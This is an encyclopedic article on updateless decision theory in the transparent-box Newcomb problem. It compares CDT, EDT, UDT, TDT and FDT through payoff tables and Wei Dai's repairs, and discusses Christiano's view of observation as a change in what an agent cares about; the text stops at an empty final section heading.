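# Updateless decision theory and the conflict between copies of an agent after the box is opened in Newcomb's problem

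## The transparent-box problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, one of the most disputed thought experiments in decision theory, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In the transparent-box variant, the player can see what is in the boxes before choosing. The player can work out which plan pays best before looking, but usually has a reason to break that plan afterward. Under the two standard theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the player should break the plan, while under the newer updateless decision theory (UDT), the player should keep to it.

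### Newcomb's original problem

A player faces two boxes. The small one is transparent and holds $1,000. The big one is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the big one. A predictor has already studied the player and forecast the choice. It put the million in the big box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is usually right, and nothing the player does now can change what is in the box.

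The argument for leaving the small box is that players who do so fare better on average. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates that, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, players who leave the small box can expect $900,000 and players who take it can expect $101,000. The argument for taking it is that the money is already in place. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, credit the standard form of this argument to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who pointed out in 1978 that taking the small box brings in $1,000 more whether the big one is full or empty. Viger, Hoefer and Viger reject the argument. They argue that a player's psychological make-up shapes both the choice and the forecast, so one cannot treat the choice as independent of what is in the box.

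### The version with see-through boxes

In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the larger prize is reduced to $10,000. The small box holds $1,000, and the big one holds either $10,000 or nothing. The predictor filled the big box if and only if it forecast that the player would leave the small box *whether the big one was full or empty*. The player looks at both boxes, then takes or leaves the small one.

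The earlier self is the player before looking in the box. The full-box self is the player after seeing $10,000, and the empty-box self is the player after seeing nothing. Only one of these two later selves ever exists, unless the predictor makes its forecast by running copies of the player.

Sources differ on what the predictor forecasts. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) and *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the predictor fills the big box if it expects the player to leave the small one upon seeing the big one full. Under that rule, the empty-box self can take the $1,000 without affecting the forecast. If the predictor instead fills the big box only when it expects the player to leave the small one whatever the player sees, a player who wants a full box must also be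 someone who would walk away from an empty one with nothing. A rule could also depend only on what the player would do upon seeing an empty box, in which case the full-box self could take both boxes without affecting the forecast.

### Four policies and what they pay

A *world* is a complete way things might turn out, including the forecast, the contents of the box and what the player does. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the player assigns to the worlds before observing anything. A *policy* specifies in advance what the player does for each observation it might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies.

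Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, whichever policy the player has. It fills the large box if it predicts that the player would leave the small box in both cases. If the player's policy is "always leave", the large box is full when the predictor is right. Under the other three policies, it is full only when the predictor is wrong.

| Policy | Forecast right (probability *q*) | Forecast wrong (probability 1 − *q*) | Expected payoff | At *q* = 0.99 |
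|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave | Box full, player gets $10,000 | Box empty, player gets $0 | 10,000*q* | $9,900 |
| Leave only if full | Box empty, player gets $1,000 | Box full, player gets $10,000 | 1,000*q* + 10,000(1 − *q*) | $1,090 |
| Always take | Box empty, player gets $1,000 | Box full, player gets $11,000 | 1,000*q* + 11,000(1 − *q*) | $1,100 |
| Take only if full | Box empty, player gets $0 | Box full, player gets $11,000 | 11,000(1 − *q*) | $110 |

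"Always leave" does better than "always take" when 10,000*q* > 1,000*q* + 11,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 0.55, so the predictor needs to be only somewhat better than chance. "Always take" beats both mixed policies unless the predictor is always right or always wrong, so "always leave" is the best of the four policies when *q* is above 0.55. Neal gets the same threshold of 0.55 for the original problem when the big prize is ten times the small one, and 0.5005 when it is a thousand times as large.

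The most relevant comparison for the empty-box self is between "always leave" and "leave only if full". These policies differ only in what the player does in front of an empty box, yet at *q* = 0.99 their expected payoffs are $8,810 apart. A player who always leaves will see an empty box one time in a hundred, so giving up the $1,000 then costs $10 on average. That is a very small price to the earlier self, but the player who meets the empty box pays the whole $1,000.

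Under the rule that MacDermott and colleagues and Arbital use, the agent gains nothing by giving up the $10. At the same accuracy, "leave only if full" pays $9,910 on average, against $9,900 for "always leave", so the earlier self would be happy for the empty-box self to take the money. Any conflict would be between the earlier self and the full-box self. If the forecast depended only on what the agent does when the box is empty, the best policy would be "take only if full", at $10,890.

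### After the player has looked

*Updating* means dropping the worlds that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one. Take an earlier self who is unsure of its own character and thinks it equally likely that it always leaves or always takes. With *q* = 0.99, its prior covers four worlds:

- it always leaves and the box is full (49.5%);
- it always leaves and the box is empty (0.5%);
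- it always takes and the box is empty (49.5%);
- it always takes and the box is full (0.5%).

If the player then sees an empty box, it rules out both worlds in which the box is full. The probabilities of the remaining two worlds rise from 0.5% and 49.5% to 1% and 99%. The player is now almost sure that it is the taking kind, and certain that it cannot get the $10,000.

CDT and EDT both start from these updated beliefs and then part ways over how to evaluate an act. Under CDT the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under EDT it chooses the act on whose performance the expected value is highest, so that it treats its own act as a piece of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues write the two quantities as follows, where *U* is the payoff, *D* the decision and *O* what the agent has observed:

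- CDT: the expected value of *U* given do(*D* = *d*) and *O* = *o*
- EDT: the expected value of *U* given *D* = *d* and *O* = *o*

The "do" stands for an outside intervention that sets the act independently of its usual causes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses smoking to explain the difference between EDT and CDT. EDT corresponds to comparing people who smoke with people who do not, and CDT to comparing what would happen if everyone smoked with what would happen if nobody did. The results would differ if a gene caused both smoking and cancer. In both theories the agent can use only its own beliefs, which may be mistaken.

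In the original problem, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend different choices. Leaving the small box does not put a million in the big one, so an agent who follows CDT takes the small box as well. But leaving it is strong evidence that the million is there, so an agent who follows EDT takes only the big box.

When the boxes are transparent, the agent sees what they contain before it chooses. The copy that sees an empty box gets $1,000 if it takes the $1,000 and nothing if it leaves it, in every world consistent with what it sees. The copy that sees a full box gets $11,000 if it takes the $1,000 and $10,000 if it leaves it. An agent that follows CDT takes the $1,000, for the same reason as before. An agent that follows EDT now takes it too, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what the box contains.

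*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) describes a version of the case that makes the appeal of this reasoning easy to see. A psychologist offers someone $1,000. If he expected the person to refuse, he has already deposited a far larger sum in their bank account. He tells the person whether he made the deposit. Either way, accepting leaves the person $1,000 better off than refusing would.

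EDT runs into a technical difficulty if the predictor never errs. To evaluate taking the small box when the other box is full, the agent has to average the payoff over worlds in which it sees a full box and takes the small one. With a flawless predictor, those worlds have probability zero, so the calculation divides zero by zero. In the example above, they had a probability of 0.5%, which gave taking the small box a definite value of $11,000. A far smaller probability would give the same value, because it cancels out. The Arbital entry stipulates some chance of error for this reason. An agent that sees a full box and imagines taking the small one can then conclude that the predictor erred, without having to doubt what it sees. CDT avoids this difficulty because it evaluates an act's effects without conditioning on the act.

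Neal reports that advocates of CDT and of EDT widely accept taking both boxes as the rational choice when the boxes are transparent, even though they know it pays badly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls taking both boxes rational while granting that most people who do so get $1,000 and almost all who leave the small box get a million (he uses the larger prize). Greene traces the dispute to what one chooses to vary. If one holds the contents of the box fixed and varies the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If one varies the player's way of deciding and lets the predictor respond to it, the players who leave the small box get rich. The payoff table compares ways of deciding, while the reasoning of the full-box and empty-box selves compares acts. Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement must be about which one should guide a player who has already looked.

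There is some evidence that ordinary people's choices also depend on not knowing. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem with an opaque box, and 65% left the small box. The same study looked at the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. Some people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move but defected when they learned it, whichever move it was. Shafir and Tversky suspected that something similar leads people to leave the small box in Newcomb's problem. The evidence is weak, since the stakes were about a dollar and the program did not exist, but it suggests that some people who leave the small box when the other is opaque would take it if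 they could see inside.

### The spiteful player

A common objection is that no accurate predictor could exist in the transparent version. A player who only wants to prove the predictor wrong can adopt the policy "take only if full". If the predictor expects this player to leave and fills the box, the player takes. If it expects the player to take and keeps the box empty, the player leaves. Neal finds such scenarios "not entirely coherent" for this reason, and adds that a player who leaves only if the box is full would make either forecast correct. These problems arise because the player sees the result of the forecast before acting, unlike in the original problem.

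The objection works against a predictor that has to forecast what the player will actually do. Arbital's entry concedes this and notes that no predictor could follow such a rule for every possible player. But the predictor in the transparent-box problem forecasts what the player *would* do in each of two hypothetical cases, and the spiteful player's policy determines both forecasts. This player would take the small box if the big box were full and leave it if the big box were empty. The predictor correctly forecasts that the player would take the small box in one of the two cases, so the big box stays empty. The player then leaves the small box and gets nothing, and the forecast is still correct. MacDermott and colleagues draw the same distinction in their diagrams, where the prediction can depend either on the player's decision or on the rule that produces it.

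A drawback of this answer is that outsiders can only partly check the predictor's record. The forecast was right if a player takes the small box after seeing the large one empty, and wrong if the player takes it after seeing the large one full. But when a player leaves the small box after seeing the large one empty, nobody can tell whether the predictor made a mistake or the player would have taken the small box had the large one been full. A player who leaves the small box after seeing the large one full has also shown only half of their policy. In Arbital's version, everyone who saw a full box left the small one, and some of those who saw an empty box were indignant about it. According to the entry, these people were probably wrong about what they would have done. The figure *q* is therefore an assumption about players' dispositions, which their visible choices support but don't fully confirm.

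A player could still try to defeat the predictor by tossing a coin in front of the boxes. Nozick ruled this out in the original problem by stipulating that anyone who randomises finds the big box empty. Neal thinks the restriction is unmotivated, though he also sees little reason for a player in the original problem to randomise. The four policies in the table cover only players who don't randomise.

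## How updateless decision theory chooses

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the player uses its prior beliefs to choose the best policy, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it sees, whereas under CDT and EDT the player compares acts after looking in the box. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where the theory was developed, describes the best agent as the one whose mapping from observations to actions is best according to its prior beliefs.

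### The procedure

An agent that follows UDT goes through four steps:

1. It lists the worlds it considers possible and gives each world *w* its prior probability, P(*w*).
2. It lists the policies open to it.
3. It works out how each policy would turn out in each world, and how much it values that outcome. This value is the utility, U. In the transparent-box problem it is simply the number of dollars.
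4. It multiplies each utility by the probability of the world, adds up the results for each policy, and follows the policy with the highest total.

As a formula, with the sum running over all worlds *w*:

V(policy) = Σ P(*w*) × U(outcome of the policy in *w*)

Here, the description of a world must leave the agent's policy open so that the agent can compare different policies in the same world. In the transparent-box problem, two worlds are enough, "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", which are the two columns of the payoff table. V is then the expected payoff in that table, so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent follows "always leave".

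V does not depend on what the agent later sees. An empty-box self that follows UDT knows that the box is empty, but it uses this knowledge only to find the right entry in its policy. The entry for "empty" is "leave", so it leaves the $1,000.

### Wei Dai's first version

The cryptographer Wei Dai published the first description of the theory in August 2009, in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post did not yet use the name UDT, according to the online chronology *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai treats the agent as a computer program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine at certain points. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that calls S with X receives Y.

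An output can also have what Dai calls logical consequences. If another program always gives the same output as S, then S's choice of output also settles what that program does. An accurate predictor contains something like this, a model of the player whose answers match the player's own. If S returns "leave" on the input "empty", this settles what the player does in front of an empty box and, as far as the predictor is accurate, what the predictor expected the player to do there.

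The agent usually can't deduce all these consequences. Dai assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies probabilities for them, and he calls the question of how to build one an open problem. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out formally. For each output Y that the agent could return on input X, it calculates

EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

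and returns the output with the highest result. E stands for a complete history of how the world programs run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that this history would occur if the agent returned Y on input X.

This rule has no updating step. Dai notes that the agent can safely ignore any world program that neither calls S with input X nor depends on its output in any other way, because that program contributes the same amount whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't need to set the probabilities of such programs to zero and rescale the rest. An agent that updates on seeing an empty box drops every world in which the box is full, including those in which it is full *because* the predictor expected the player to walk away from an empty one. An agent that follows Dai's rule keeps those worlds, since its output affects what happens in them.

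### The two numbered copies

Dai found a fault in this version within six months. He had assumed that an agent that picks the best output for each input would follow the best policy overall, because its copies all reason in the same way. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (Dai, 2010) gives an apparent counterexample. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

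There are four possible mappings from numbers to choices:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Under the first version of UDT, copy 1 considers only its output for the input "1". Choosing either A or B brings in $20 if copy 2 chooses the other option and nothing if copy 2 chooses the same one. Nothing in the problem favours either option, and copy 2 is in the same position. If both break the tie by the same rule, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, they choose the same option and get nothing.

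Dai's repair, which he named UDT1.1, has each copy put its number aside at first. The copy goes through all four mappings and picks the best one, and only then looks up the entry for its own number. Two mappings still tie at $20, but the tie is now harmless. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same mapping, say "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B". In McAllister's notation, the agent now calculates

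EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for each mapping f, and then returns whatever the best mapping assigns to X. The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so the agent has to do it only once.

Under the first version, the copies get the $20 if their mathematical intuition is chosen so that copy 1 is certain the other will choose B and copy 2 is certain the other will choose A. The formal rule permits these beliefs, but it also permits beliefs that lead both copies to choose A. The only reason to prefer the first set is that it produces the right answer.

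The fault appears only when copies receive different inputs. If both copies received the same input and got the money for choosing the same option, a single choice of output would settle what both do. The repair is straightforward only if the copies have the same program and preferences, since copies that wanted different things might disagree about which mapping is best.

### The same fault in front of the boxes

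In the transparent-box problem, the full-box self and the empty-box self also receive different inputs, so the first version can go wrong. Suppose an agent following it sees a full box and is certain that it would take the $1,000 if the box were empty. Leaving the $1,000 then amounts to the policy "leave only if full", worth $1,090, and taking it amounts to "always take", worth $1,100, so the agent takes it. Now suppose the agent sees an empty box and is certain that it would take the $1,000 if the box were full. Leaving the $1,000 amounts to "take only if full", worth $110, and taking it again amounts to "always take", so the agent takes it here as well. Taking is better in each case if the agent would take in the other, so the agent ends up with $1,100 on average although $9,900 was available.

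An agent has to be quite pessimistic to get stuck like this. If it treats its output for the other input as an independent uncertainty, leaving a full box is better once it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it would leave an empty one. Leaving an empty box is better once it thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that it would leave a full one. An agent using the first version may therefore well arrive at "always leave", but the rule doesn't guarantee it. The repaired version compares all four policies directly, so the agent cannot get stuck. From here on, "UDT" means the repaired version.

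### Timeless and functional decision theory

In both updateless decision theory (UDT) and the older timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should treat its choice as the output of a computation that others may also run or predict. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) adds abstract computations to the diagrams that causal decision theorists use. When a TDT agent considers leaving the small box in Newcomb's original problem, it also supposes that the predictor's model of it output "leave", so it leaves the box. But a UDT agent picks a policy covering every state of knowledge it might be in, while a TDT agent picks an act for its present state of knowledge, after updating on what it sees, such as an empty box.

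Functional decision theory (FDT) is closer to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but if they are working on the same sum, they will show the same answer. An FDT agent chooses the act *a* with the highest

expected value of U given do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)

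where P is its probabilities, G is a diagram of what depends on what, and *x* is what it has observed. FDT(P, G, *x*) stands for the output of the agent's own decision function when it observes *x*.

FDT differs from CDT mainly in how its formula uses the observation. CDT conditions on the observation, so the agent calculates its expected payoff only across worlds that fit what it has seen. In FDT's formula, the observation identifies which output of the decision function the agent supposes to be different. An FDT agent that sees an empty box instead of a full one therefore asks about a different output, but it doesn't exclude any worlds.

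Yudkowsky and Soares work this through for a transparent-box problem with a million dollars and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Their predictor follows the same rule as Arbital's and considers only what the player would do upon seeing a full box. An FDT agent that sees a full box, and knows that it would take from an empty one, compares two sums:

- Leave: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
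- Take: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

An updateless agent that sees the million in the large box leaves the small box, because it reasons that if it took the small box, it would most likely have found the large one empty. If the large box is empty, the agent takes the $1,000, which costs it nothing under this rule.

The formula picks one output for one observation, as Dai's first version does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to have the agent compare whole policies, and that this makes no difference to the cases in their paper. The choice of formulation can matter under the stricter rule, where the predictor also considers what the player would do in front of an empty box. An agent using the single-output formula could then get stuck at "always take", for the reasons given above.

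| Theory | What the agent compares | Does it drop worlds after observing? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Acts | Yes |
| TDT | Outputs of its computation, given what it now knows | Yes |
| FDT, main formula | Outputs for the observation it has made | No |
| UDT, first version | Outputs for the input it has received | No |
| UDT, repaired version | Whole policies | No |

FDT and UDT also share an unsolved problem. The agent has to work out what would happen if its program gave an output that it does not give. For a program with a fixed output, this is logically impossible, like a different answer to 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims that may turn out to be contradictory. Dai's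 mathematical intuition does not provide a satisfactory account either. The transparent-box problem avoids the difficulty because its description already states how the forecast varies with the player's policy.

### When updating and planning agree

Most decisions don't involve a predictor, and in many of them an agent that updates does what it would have planned to do. The formula for V shows when this happens.

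Assume for simplicity that the agent makes one observation in each world. One can then sort the worlds by what the agent observes in them and write V as a sum over observations:

V(policy) = Σ P(*o*, under the policy) × (average U in the worlds where the agent sees *o*, under the policy)

This is only a rearrangement and always holds. Now add two conditions. First, the policy makes no difference to what the agent observes in any world, so that the probability of each observation is a fixed number P(*o*). Second, what the agent gets in a world where it sees *o* depends only on what it does after seeing *o*. Write v(*o*, *a*) for the average utility of act *a* in those worlds. The sum becomes

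V(policy) = Σ P(*o*) × v(*o*, the act that the policy prescribes after *o*)

Each act now appears in only one term, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. P(*o*) scales the term without changing which act is best. The other factor, v(*o*, *a*), is an average over the worlds that fit the observation, weighted by their rescaled probabilities. A CDT agent that has updated on *o* calculates the same average, and so does an EDT agent, unless its act would give it more evidence about which world it is in. Every later self therefore endorses its part of the plan, and the acts that the later selves think best together form a best plan.

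In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states this kind of agreement as a general principle. A plan is "rationally choosable" if an agent who was sure of following it could rationally settle on it in advance. It is "rationally implementable" if at each later point the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency means that the same plans pass both tests, as they do when V splits up as above.

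Suppose a coin toss, rather than a prediction, decides whether the big box is filled. The player sees a full box half the time whatever its policy, and what it does in front of an empty box has no effect on what it gets from a full one. "Always take" is worth 0.5 × 11,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $6,000, and "always leave" is worth $5,000. The earlier self, the full-box self and the empty-box self all want to take the small box. In the original game, the earlier self wants to leave it only because of the predictor.

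Dai gives an example with more than one observation. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Dai's agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score. That function returns the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, and 3/8 after two. Dai's agent never updates, but its predictions are the same as an updating agent's. The derivation still applies because the predictions don't affect the draws and the total score is a sum in which each part depends on only one prediction.

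The split can fail in two ways. One is in the transparent-box problem, where the policy changes how probable the observations are. Under "always leave", the full-box term is 0.99 × 10,000 = $9,900 and the empty-box term is 0.01 × 0 = $0. If the player decides to take the $1,000 when the box is empty, the empty-box term rises to 0.99 × 1,000 = $990, but the full-box term falls to 0.01 × 10,000 = $100. The empty-box self compares $0 with $1,000 and sees a gain. Because it has already updated on seeing the empty box, it doesn't count the rise in that observation's probability from 1% to 99%. The earlier self counts this change and sees a loss of $8,810. Under CDT and EDT, "always leave" is therefore choosable in Schwarz's sense but not implementable.

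The other way the split can fail is that what the agent does after one observation changes its payoff after another. In Dai's example of the numbered copies, one copy sees a 1 and the other sees a 2 whatever their policy, but what copy 1 gets for choosing A depends on what copy 2 does. The copies still don't disagree, because once they have settled on a mapping worth $20, neither could do better by departing from it alone. So when V doesn't split, the later selves may still agree with the plan, but they aren't guaranteed to. They do disagree with it in counterfactual mugging, where a fair coin fixes the odds of each observation and a player who has lost the toss is asked to pay for the sake of what it would have received if it had won.

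### What the best policy costs the empty-box self

No change to the best policy can raise its expected payoff under the prior. Changing what the agent does after some observation produces another policy, which was already on the list. If that policy had a higher V, the agent would have chosen it. Under "always leave", the empty-box self wants to make an exception when the box is empty. The policy with this exception is "leave only if full", which is worth $1,090. That figure already includes the 1% chance of a wrong forecast, so the player cannot do better by hoping that the predictor will miss the exception.

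This result depends on the prior, and people can dispute which prior is right. If the player thought the predictor was right less than 55% of the time, no policy would improve on "always take". The result is also close to true by definition. It means that an agent that already accepts V as its standard will never have a reason to revise its plan, but it doesn't show that V is the right standard for an agent who has looked. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares want to measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. He rejects that measure.

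The empty-box self, meanwhile, sees $1,000 that it could take, but under UDT it goes home with nothing. This missed $1,000 does not appear in the UDT calculation for the world in which the forecast is wrong. If the player's policy were to take the $1,000 when the box is empty and leave it when the box is full, a correct forecast would have left the box empty, so a wrong one would have filled it and the player would have received $10,000. The empty-box self gets its figure of $1,000 by holding the contents of the box fixed, whereas UDT lets them change with the policy. Greene traces the whole dispute to this difference.

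## Opening the box as a change in what the agent cares about

The earlier self and the empty-box self disagree, although both want money. In July 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the player's preferences change when it looks into the box. Before looking, the player cares about every version of itself in proportion to its probability. Once it sees an empty box, it stops caring about the versions that see a full one, so taking the $1,000 is then a sensible way to get what it wants. Christiano thinks a difference in preferences explains the gap between EDT and UDT better than a difference in rules of choice does. In his view, people find the transparent-box problem hard because they are unsure what they want.

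In an interview transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano treats the question of whether to update as independent of the choice between CDT and EDT, so a causal or an evidential theory can either update or not. For example, he places Yudkowsky on the causal side, even though Yudkowsky accepts updatelessness. Christiano's diagnosis concerns only updating, so it does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's original problem.

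### The creature whose goals change at midnight

Christiano's first example of dynamic inconsistency is a creature that pursues its goals rationally each day, but whose goals change completely at midnight. On Monday it wants to create art and beauty, and on Tuesday it wants joy and happiness. On Monday the creature would like to stop the change, and it should plan with the change in mind. On Tuesday it has no special reason to return to art just because the same body made art the day before. Christiano thinks it is a matter of wording whether this is one agent or a series of agents. The successive selves may find reasons to cooperate, but so might unrelated agents in the same position.

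Milder forms of this are common. LessWrong's entry on UDT mentions people who plan in the evening to get up early but prefer a few more minutes in bed when the alarm rings. They discount the future hyperbolically, giving a reward too much weight as it gets closer. Discounting at a constant rate would remove the inconsistency. It would not help the midnight creature, because none of its goals last from one day to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, and allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for them.

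Christiano assumes that the creature acts each day on that day's goals, but standard decision theory doesn't settle whether an agent who expects its preferences to change should act on the current ones or the future ones. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) makes this point with the example of someone who knows that their preferences between two options will reverse in two hours. In some cases the current preferences seem right to use when choosing now, in others the future ones do, and in others both seem to count.

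The creature obviously has new goals on Tuesday. Whether the player in front of the boxes does is less obvious, since it wanted money before it looked and still wants money afterwards. Christiano uses his next three cases to argue that the player's goals change too.

### The bell and the two cities

Paul Christiano imagines that at 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. If someone asks him then whether the Paul who hears the bell or the Paul who hears nothing should stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would strongly prefer that the Paul who heard nothing stub his toe.

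In this case, a simple explanation works without any change of preference. He cared about Paul all along, and at 8 he learned which of two possible worlds was real.

In the next version, someone duplicates him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to different cities. The bell will ring in only one of the cities. Until 8, neither copy knows which city it is in, and neither cares which of them stubs a toe. Then one copy hears the bell and wants the other to stub its toe instead. This copy hasn't ruled out any world, because it already knew that there was a Paul in each city. It has gained only a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which of the two it is. The easy explanation therefore needs a small repair. It must say that he cared all along about "me" and learned at 8 which Paul that was.

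Christiano then goes back to the man before the copying, who knows exactly what is about to happen. There is only one of him, so he isn't unsure which copy he is. He cares about both of the copies that will soon exist. At some point between the copying and the bell, his concern narrows to one of them.

### Did he only learn who he was?

Someone who thinks the man's preferences stayed constant can still say that he cared about himself throughout and was unsure which copy he would *become*. Christiano finds this unpersuasive because he sees no reason to think there is a fact about which copy the man will become. The man can know everything about both copies, including where each will be and what each will hear, so this would have to be a further fact beyond all of that.

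Many people find it hard to give up, though. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky considers the view that no thread connects one experience to the next, which would make it meaningless to say that in five seconds he will be himself and not Britney Spears. He has trouble accepting this view and can't dismiss the question of what he will see happen next.

Even if the defender is right that there is such a fact, it doesn't remove the conflict. Wei Dai gives a case that shows this in the discussion under his post *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011). An egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Suppose the egoist thinks he will become one of the two copies, with an even chance of being either.

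| Who is evaluating | Chooser keeps 1 unit | Chooser gives the other copy 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Man before copying, who cares about both copies | 1 | 2 |
| Man before copying, who thinks he will become one of them | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Chooser after copying, who cares only about itself | 1 | 0 |

The two descriptions of the earlier man differ by a factor of two but rank the options the same way. On either description, he wants the chooser to give, while the chooser wants to keep. Christiano concludes that the dispute is about words. We can say either that the man's preferences change, or that they stay fixed but contain a concept, "the real me", whose meaning changes.

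A contributor to the same discussion compares the second description to a number that a computer stores to record the position of some data in a file. If someone copies that number to a computer with different files, it picks out different data. A preference about "me" is indexical in the same way, because what it is about depends on who holds it, so two copies can have word-for-word the same preference and want opposite things.

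Christiano presents the narrowing of concern as a fact about himself and probably most other people. He doesn't think rationality requires it, since one can imagine minds that care about all creatures equally or about all nearby copies of themselves. People's concern for their copies also comes in degrees. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* discusses the intuition that one's death matters less if an identical copy lives on. This intuition is weaker for copies in other branches of a quantum universe, and weaker still for copies in other possible worlds. The post does not identify a theory that explains why.

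### Dollars instead of stubbed toes

A stubbed toe hurts only the person who stubs it, but Christiano also considers an altruist who would spend any extra money on making the world better. In the two-city case, the altruist's preferences never change. He would pay $1 to give his copy $2 both before and after the bell, because the copy will spend the money just as well.

If there is only one city, and the bell either rings or doesn't, the altruist has to consider whether he cares about people in the world that didn't happen, a question the egoist could ignore. Suppose a predictor would give $2 to charity if the bell stayed silent, provided it expected him to give up $1 if the bell rang. At 7 a.m. he thinks this is a good deal, because it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 to charity on average. Then the bell rings. Giving up the dollar is a pure loss if he now cares only about people in the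 world he is in, but it remains a good deal if he still cares about the people who would have existed in the silent world. Christiano says that people's intuitions differ on this, and that a mind could work either way without being irrational.

The answer may also depend on why the bell rang. If it rang by chance, the altruist can imagine distant planets or other quantum branches where someone just like him heard nothing. He could then give up the dollar for the sake of people he thinks are real. But suppose the bell was set to ring if the quadrillionth digit of pi is even. That digit is the same everywhere, so if it made the bell ring here, it couldn't have kept the bell silent anywhere else. Someone who didn't know the digit would still have wanted to commit to giving up the dollar. After hearing the bell, the altruist can keep to that commitment only by caring about a logically impossible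 world.

In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, one contributor argues that even a multiverse doesn't help when the outcome depends on a digit of pi. Another replies that players elsewhere would face the same problem with a different digit. This reply works only if the altruist may count a problem about a different digit as the same problem.

Christiano says that learning what his world is like changes his indexical preferences but leaves his altruistic ones roughly stable, partly because he isn't certain that his world is the real one. In the transparent-box problem, he focuses on a player who would spend the money only on itself.

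### Zero concern gives the same choices as updating

We can show exactly why a change of concern could be mistaken for a change of belief. Each world *w* is a description of events up to the moment of choice, including what is in the box. P(*w*) is again the prior probability of *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) is the utility of act *a* in that world. Let O be the set of worlds that fit what the agent has observed, and let P(O) be their total probability, which must be above zero.

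An agent that updates gives act *a* the value

E(*a*) = Σ (P(*w*) / P(O)) × U(*a*, *w*), summed over the worlds in O

Another agent keeps its prior and changes its concern. It multiplies the utility in each world by a weight c(*w*), which is 1 for worlds in O and 0 for all others. It gives act *a* the value

C(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × c(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*), summed over all worlds

The worlds outside O contribute nothing to this sum. What is left is the sum of P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*) over the worlds in O, so

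C(*a*) = P(O) × E(*a*)

P(O) is positive and the same for every act. Multiplying all the values by it can't change their order, so the two agents always rank the acts the same way.

The earlier self that thought it was equally likely to be the always-leaving or the always-taking kind had a 50% prior probability of seeing an empty box. After seeing one and updating, it values taking the small box at $1,000 and leaving it at $0. If it instead keeps its prior and stops caring about the worlds with a full box, it values taking at 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 and leaving at $0, so it takes the money in both cases.

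An observer therefore can't tell from the player's choice whether its beliefs or its concerns have changed. A side bet wouldn't help. Suppose the observer offers a one-cent ticket that pays a million dollars if the big box is full. A player who is certain that the box is empty refuses, since the ticket can't win. A player who still gives a full box a probability of 50%, but doesn't care what happens in that case, also refuses, since money is of no use to it there. The player's choices depend only on the product P(*w*) × c(*w*), and the same product can be divided between the two factors in different ways.

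### Reasons to prefer one description

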